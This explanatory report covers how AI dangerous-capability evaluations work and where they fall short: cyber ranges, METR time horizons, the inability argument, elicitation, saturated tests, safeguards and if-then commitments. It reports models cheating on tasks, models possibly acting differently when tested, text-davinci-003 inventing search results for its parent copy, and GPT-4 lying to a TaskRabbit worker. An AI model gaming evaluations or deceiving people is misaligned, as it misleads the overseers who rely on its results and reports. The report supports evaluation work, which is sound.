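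The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. AISI had deliberately built a vulnerable route into the network, the network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

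The table shows how many attempts fully succeeded on this range and two others. The figures for the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Simulated target | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a small company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
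| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because each version made only ten attempts. The first successes on Cooling Tower are somewhat better evidence that the later version had improved.

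Irregular, an AI security company, runs more realistic tests, using real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy targets rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On medium targets it rose from 15% to 30%, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model succeeded against any target in the top category. Both models did slightly better on hard targets than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels do not quite match how difficult the targets are for models.

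### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. This time AISI left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find one.

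AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models took over the target in every completed run without human help. An unrelated technical fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or computation. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a strong result, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%.

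The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 (2026), in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, noted that this compares passing a test with building one. The time a human team would take to attack the same network would be a better comparison.

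AISI tested both models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders and responding. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further simplifications. AISI had turned off some built-in protections for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. The models also had a single narrow goal.

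A setup mistake also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version of the range.

Other conditions made the tests harder for the models. They had no internet access, and the small network offered fewer ways in, although it was also easier to navigate. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human guide might have improved their results. AISI therefore treats the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

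AISI has now measured how often these models can take over a hardened network under the conditions it set. It did not measure whether they could avoid detection by a security team, keep their access or do serious damage with it, or how much they would help a human attacker. Anyone who concludes that the models endanger well-defended companies has to assume at least some of these things. The July break-in at Hugging Face makes that assumption more plausible, because the target was a real company, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

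### METR's time horizon

AI research and long unsupervised work have no harmful end product to test for, so evaluators mostly measure how difficult a task a model can finish by itself. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner, since models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

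METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

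p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 0.6. For a four-hour task, (4/40)^0.6 is about 0.25, so its chance of success is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. Such a model would do half of all week-long tasks and still fail one in five that take a person half a day.

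The curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November and added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

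METR needed longer tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones to measure well. METR (2026) had already expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours measured with that collection unreliable. Calibrating long tasks is expensive because it means paying several professionals to spend days on each, so horizons of a week or more will probably stay less certain than short ones.

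Cheating can distort the measure even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often found ways to pass a task without doing the work. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

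The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

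A computer can check the answers to nearly all the tasks behind the time horizon. This is the most serious limitation for judging AI research, because models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of ability, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

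A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do large, well-defined programming tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model can speed up research as a whole, because researchers also have to choose what to work on, wait for experiments and interpret unclear results. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but probably unable to fully automate AI research.

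METR has also tried to estimate the speed-up itself. In a study published in November, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reported. This estimate is much closer than any time horizon to what Anthropic's own threshold for automated research describes. It does not show whether faster research would lead to severe harm, which depends on what the resulting models can do and how well people can control them.

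## How much does a low score prove?

For several years, most models scored low on dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers treated this as a reason to release them. Researchers call this the inability argument, meaning that a model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were largely relying on this argument at the time, whether or not they said so.

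### The premises of the inability argument

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify releasing advanced AI, breaks the argument into six premises. In simplified form, they are:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause severe harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed safe proxy tasks, and a model that can't do these tasks can't carry out the harmful plans either.
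3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training aimed specifically at them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks after release, even if it learns from use or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans, compared with real users and the model.

If all six claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm in any realistic setting. The test result supports only the third. The second and fourth together mean that the test will find the ability whenever it is there, which is much harder to establish than the score. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may have causes other than inability.

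The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities is very strong when it works. It does not depend on refusals or filters, so it would still hold if someone stole the weights or the developer published them. But *Safety Cases* rates it as weak for more capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

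Goemans and colleagues applied the argument to hacking. In their example, the developer has to show that a model cannot raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity. They would start with the easiest harmful attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They also note that the argument could fail if, for example, evaluators under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly.

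### Two invented examples

Even a well-designed test can miss an ability by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model tries to break into a test network 50 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 6%. At a 6% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

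Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, the average attempt at a hacking task cost around $10 with a large budget. At that price, 300 attempts at one task would cost about $3,000, which is affordable for a few tasks but expensive for hundreds.

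Running more attempts only reduces the effect of bad luck. If the model failed because the evaluators gave it poor tools, it might fail 3,000 times for the same reason, and the calculation would give a very low figure that was wrong.

A second invented example takes the quality of the test into account. Evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is there, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is not. Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 200 that have the ability, the test misses 40. Of the 800 that lack it, 760 correctly get a low score. That makes 800 low scores, 40 of which belong to dangerous models:

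P(ability, given a low score) = 40 ÷ (40 + 760) = 5%

The low score is real evidence because it reduces the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 5%. Whether 5% is low enough to release the model depends on how bad the harm would be.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the test detects the ability only half the time, there is still about a 12% chance that a model with a low score has it. If the test is as good as before but the evaluators start out 60% sure that the model has the ability, the chance after a low score is 24%. A low score on the same test is therefore less reassuring when people have more reason to suspect that the model has the ability, as they usually do with a newer and stronger one.

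In practice, evaluators seldom have such neat figures. Goemans and colleagues avoided setting a numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that helps it work through many steps, or train it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeating these adjustments on a set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further effort brings little improvement.

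Evaluators who skip this work can badly underestimate a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, cites experiments by METR in which the elicitation method affected results on some tasks much more than the model version did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound, which an outsider with better software or more computation could exceed. It recommends that developers publish the test conditions along with the score.

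The simplest way to underestimate a model's capabilities is to stop it too early. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process on each task. These limits used to matter little because most models soon got stuck anyway. But AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

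AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, found that a fixed token budget misses the most worrying successes first, because the tasks that take people longest also need the most tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task they could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low budget also makes progress look slower than it is.

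Bigger budgets help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of healthcare questions, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The evidence for hidden ability is therefore much stronger in hacking than in biology, where a model usually can't find out whether its advice would work in a laboratory.

Models may also recognise a test and perform differently on it.

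Still, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability. A developer who has tried thoroughly to draw out a model's dangerous abilities and found none has a much better case that it lacks them than one who ran a quick quiz.

### New methods after release

Even a thorough test covers only the methods available at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that people can add to a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. Most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1% of what the original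 training cost. The figures are dated because the review predates today's models, and they come from published results rather than new experiments. But the review shows how a model could become more dangerous after release without its developer doing anything.

A developer can allow for this with a safety buffer, setting its warning threshold well below the level where it thinks real danger begins. Evaluators need tasks of graded difficulty to measure the buffer. For example, a model that can find a flaw only when someone points it to the right file is probably far from running an attack by itself. How large the buffer needs to be depends on a forecast of how quickly methods will improve.

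After release, a developer can keep watching for new methods that make a model dangerous and withdraw the model if one appears, but only while the developer controls the weights. Before an open-weight release, evaluators have to anticipate what people will do with the model for as long as anyone uses it, including training it further on dangerous material. So a low score that justifies selling access to a model may not justify publishing its weights.

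### Time and access for outside testers

Outside testers can check a developer's elicitation, but only if they have enough time. METR's standard evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Testers often get less time than that. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems, but lack the time to design new tests or repeat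 failed ones. But longer testing can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the final version.

Testers also need suitable access to the model. If they can use only the public version, they may mistake a refusal for inability. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

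| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without refusal training, read its reasoning, and switch off filters | Basic facts about training data, tools and the developer's own tests, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
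| AL2 | Train it on their own data and see how likely it considers each possible next word | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the test results |

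Testers are less likely to miss an ability at each higher level of access. With AL1, they can only sample the model's answers, so they face the problem of the 50 failed attempts. With AL2, they can sometimes calculate the chance of a rare answer directly, without asking hundreds of times. They can also train the model on the task, as the inability argument requires. With AL3, they can look inside the model for knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

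More access also increases the risk to the developer. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and someone with deep access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already provide AL2, because testers can work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with full internal access.

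*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted which kind of access the testers had. Without that information, readers can't tell whether "outside experts found nothing" describes a month of determined work or a few days with a model that kept refusing.

### When models score too high

Many tests are now saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

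Suppose the same 1,000 imaginary models, 200 of which have the dangerous ability, take an easy quiz. Of the dangerous models, 98% score high, but so do 80% of the harmless ones. Only 196 of the 836 high scores, or 23%, would come from dangerous models, so a high score would barely change the evaluators' original estimate of 20%. A low score would reduce that estimate to about 2%, which is why easy tests were very useful while models still failed them.

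Models quickly stopped failing dangerous capability tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

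At first, some developers continued to argue that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI said its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* objected that OpenAI's o3 model had nearly saturated one of the four biology tests the company reported, and had matched or beaten experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how these scores supported its conclusion, or what result would have changed it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

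The objection is good, although it does not show that o3 was dangerous. OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that high scores on written questions would translate into success in a laboratory, and the eight-week trial with novices later supported that doubt. But in that case, OpenAI's argument for safety depended on the doubt rather than the scores, and OpenAI needed to defend it.

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these results were not enough to show that the risk was high, and slow laboratory trials had not settled the question.

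Automated AI research had the same problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher's personal view, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. The researchers knew the work well, but outsiders have some reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff. METR, which didn't have enough long tasks, estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60.

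Harder tests would help, but the same author calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million. New models might also score near the maximum on the tests before the tests were finished. The author expects that, at the current rate of progress, by mid-2027 no test from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous ability.

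Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer can report such results honestly. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

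### From ability to safeguards

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to base its case for release on safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication Transformer that this was a move from saying that the AI cannot do dangerous things to saying that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, who studies ways of controlling AI, predicted that developers would no longer be able to argue within a year that their models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic's February 2026 statement suggests that his prediction was about right for biology.

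*Safety Cases* calls the replacement a control argument. It has much the same premises, except that the red team now looks for ways around the safeguards and the developer must also keep the weights secure. The developer therefore still faces the difficulty of proving a negative. For example, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but the value of that statement depends on how hard and how skilfully people had looked.

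A determined search will probably find a vulnerability. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of harmful request, the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. A realistic control argument is therefore that an attack would be too slow, difficult or conspicuous for the people in the threat model, not that it would be impossible.

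### Results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model both without its safeguards and with them. The first result estimates the harm if the safeguards fail, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. Either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be dangerous if someone steals it, while one that answers them all may be harmless because its answers are useless.

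| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Consistently refuses | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable models |
| Dangerous ability found | Consistently refuses | May be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, but not with open weights |
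| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Not ready for any kind of release |

The second row matters for the dispute about existing and future models. Weak safeguards on a harmless model do little damage now, but they reveal a problem that the developer should fix before it builds a dangerous model.

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although customers could remove those safeguards by training the model further. Anthropic reported only results from a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. OpenAI reported both for o1. Because some details could help attackers, Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, if they give government bodies the full results.

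Practice has since improved, at least at Anthropic. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and the system card identifies which one Anthropic used in each test. Outside testers received versions with refusal training, without it, or both. But Anthropic chose the version for its own tests according to context, so readers cannot always compare the two results.

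## Why did early evaluators say the tests were mainly for future models?

The people who built the first dangerous-capability evaluations mostly thought the models of 2023 were too weak to cause a catastrophe. They tested those models anyway, partly to check this and partly to learn how to test the stronger models they expected within a few years.

### Testing whether a model could copy itself

One of the first groups to do this work was ARC Evals, which later became METR. It was then part of a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, who led the group, thought a developer might release a catastrophic model because it wrongly believed the model was safe, or because it knew the danger but felt forced by competitors to go ahead. Good tests could correct the mistaken belief. If developers also agreed in advance which results would require protections, each would have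 less reason to fear that its rivals were skipping them.

ARC Evals started by asking whether a model could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid shutdown. Many of the catastrophes the group could imagine involved a model spreading across the internet like this. The researchers also expected models to gain this ability before they could improve themselves without help.

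The evaluators connected the model to a small program that let it run commands on a server, write out its reasoning and hand subtasks to copies of itself. Then they gave it parts of the problem, such as renting a server, writing a convincing phishing message or improving its own tools. Where the real action would have harmed someone or broken the law, a person simulated the outside world's responses. When the model made a mistake, a researcher could correct it and see whether the model then finished the task or ran into new trouble. This gave them some idea of how far the model was from succeeding, which they could not have learned from recording the failure alone.

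In early 2023, text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models, was far from having the dangerous capabilities being tested. In one trial, it had to make a small change to its own program. A copy of the model searched the code for the relevant lines, but the search returned nothing. The copy then wrote a false report of matches, with an invented summary of them, for the copy that had assigned the task.

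OpenAI also gave ARC early access to GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as "ineffective" at replicating itself and acquiring resources. But this result was weaker evidence about the released model than it sounded, because ARC had not trained GPT-4 specifically for these tasks, and the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions ARC tested.

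The test became famous because GPT-4 wrote deceptive messages to get a person to help it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The person was a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human suggested and helped with some of the steps. The episode shows that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie, but not that it could plan and carry out the whole scheme by itself.

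Later in 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. Even so, the group warned that its tests could not rule out the ability to replicate in the next generation of models, unless someone also tested those models partway through training. The group's announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, called the work a pilot study for models larger than any yet trained.

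### The premises of the argument

Barnes and others who wanted to prepare for later models relied on roughly the following argument:

1. Existing models cannot cause a catastrophe.
2. Larger ones might, perhaps within a few years.
3. Good tests, agreed thresholds and working safeguards take longer to build than one generation of models lasts.
4. Developers are more willing to make commitments before those commitments cost them anything.
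5. Therefore, the main value of testing now is that it prepares people for later models.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that what people learn from weak models will still be useful when they test strong ones. It concerns only catastrophes, so someone who cares more about the smaller harms existing models already cause could accept every premise and still want different tests.

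People who accept the argument can prepare by practising on existing models, as ARC Evals did, by designing tests that will still be hard for the next models, or by using test results to decide whether to train the next model at all. Google practised on its first Gemini models by testing them for hacking, persuasion and weapons knowledge. *Gemini* (2023) describes these tests as an early warning system that showed where the company would need to invest in safety.

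### If-then commitments

A warning is only useful if somebody acts on it. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a longtime AI risk researcher, helped METR develop a kind of promise that could link test results to action. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives its general form. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are ready.

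His main example is a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. The commitment would apply if the model gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.

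Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the future could all accept such a promise. Those who expected dangerous models soon would expect it to bring in protections soon, while those who thought such models would never arrive would expect it to require little more than some testing. A company could also use the promise to plan. If it expected a dangerous ability in three years, its security staff would know how long they had to prepare.

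He acknowledged that the promises suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises would probably not keep risks low without regulation. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Early commitments were vague, and the people who wrote them knew it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing them early and improving them later, as companies do with software. Thorough research could have taken years, and by then models might already have had dangerous capabilities.

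### Tests that the next models could not easily pass

By 2024 some evaluators worried that they were practising on tests that would soon be useless. In August, Luca Righetti argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that a model that failed a biology quiz was probably safe, but that passing didn't show it was dangerous. Sceptics could reasonably say that making a weapon was much harder than answering questions. Evaluators would then write a harder quiz, and sceptics would raise the same objection when a model passed it.

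Righetti thought models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. This forecast was good, at least for biology. Later in 2024, another post on Planned Obsolescence, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, argued that OpenAI's results did not clearly support its claim that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons.

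Righetti proposed starting from a test that would convince almost everyone and working backwards. In the ideal test, non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, access to the kind of laboratory someone might build in a garage, and perhaps three months. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves. Righetti admitted that people might still disagree about the result, such as whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action.

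In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) made a similar proposal. He listed six abilities that might justify burdensome protections, including the ability to greatly improve a moderately resourced state's cyber operations and the ability to make AI research much faster. For each, he wanted a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passed it, no practical test could show that the model was safe, so developers should assume that it might well have the dangerous ability. Evaluators could also design tests that are easier to run, using tasks that a model would have to manage before it could pass the limit eval.

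Evaluators can prepare such tests without a dangerous model to try them on. Karnofsky suggested having a human expert play the part of a future AI and text advice to novices working in a laboratory. The researchers would learn which steps were hardest and where advice helped most, and could turn the conversations into automated tests. If novices failed even with the expert's advice, there would be less reason to worry about an AI adviser.

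Shevlane and colleagues recommended that the tests also cover a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators could watch models approach a danger level and use the same tests on later, more capable models. If a test is so hard that every existing model scores zero, evaluators can't use it to see how quickly models are improving.

### Deciding before training

Shevlane and colleagues thought the first line of defence was to avoid training a model that was both dangerous enough and badly enough aligned to cause extreme harm. They did not take it for granted that a developer would build its next model, although a developer can practise testing and design harder tests while assuming that it will.

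Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, using models from earlier runs or small experiments, and to forecast from the results what the planned model would do. If the forecast was worrying, the developer could investigate the cause, change its training methods or train a smaller model. They also wanted developers to run tests at regular intervals during training, and advised them not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because they might need to delay it.

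*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly suggested that researchers might find ways to predict dangerous abilities from a model's training data, algorithm and computation, so that developers could avoid creating them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted a much weaker version of this idea. According to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), they promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" let each company decide when an early assessment is needed.

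Using the tests to decide whether to start a training run requires the most accurate forecasts. ARC Evals could practise on GPT-4 without knowing when a dangerous model would arrive. Evaluators designing a limit eval have to know what a dangerous ability would look like, but they can be wrong about the date. A company deciding whether to train a model has to predict what that model will be able to do. If it overestimates the danger, it gives up a useful model unnecessarily, and if it underestimates the danger, it creates the model it was trying to avoid. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that some abilities appear only at larger scale, which makes such predictions much harder. Evidence that practice was worthwhile therefore doesn't show that developers could have made good decisions before training.

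### How the premises have held up

The models of 2023 were probably as weak as the evaluators thought. OpenAI later ran its own replication tasks on a newer model, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 attempts, although the model completed some of the steps. Years of public use are also evidence, since very many people have had access to these models, with better tools than ARC Evals had, and nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with one.

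In 2023 the claim that larger models might be dangerous was based largely on expert opinion and on how fast models were improving. Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many researchers were worried, but it is weak evidence of what later models could do. The evidence is now much better for hacking, where OpenAI has rated a model Critical, than for biological weapons.

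Good tests also take a long time. Righetti called for a large laboratory trial in August 2024. The closest match, an eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, appeared 18 months later, after developers had released stronger models. The success rate with models was about 5%, the figure Righetti had wondered about, but it meant little by itself because people without models did about as well.

The time it takes to build a test is a good reason to start early, but if that is longer than a generation of models lasts, evaluators have to design the test for models two or three generations away, which they know least about. Safeguards have the same problem. In 2023 Anthropic described its nearer safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would require.

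Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first policy to the next level of protections, which it switched on in May 2025. The level after that was much harder to prepare for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. It would probably have meant protecting the weights against state-backed attacks. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models enough to have a similar effect.

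### Promises made before they cost anything

Painter (2025), who advised companies as METR's policy director, reports in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that companies made commitments readily while the thresholds seemed distant. As the thresholds got closer, companies worried more about the cost and increasingly asked whether the required security was commercially viable. A company of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

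An early promise is easy to get because it requires little of the company when it is made, and for the same reason it is a poor guide to what the company will do later. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a breach of trust. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

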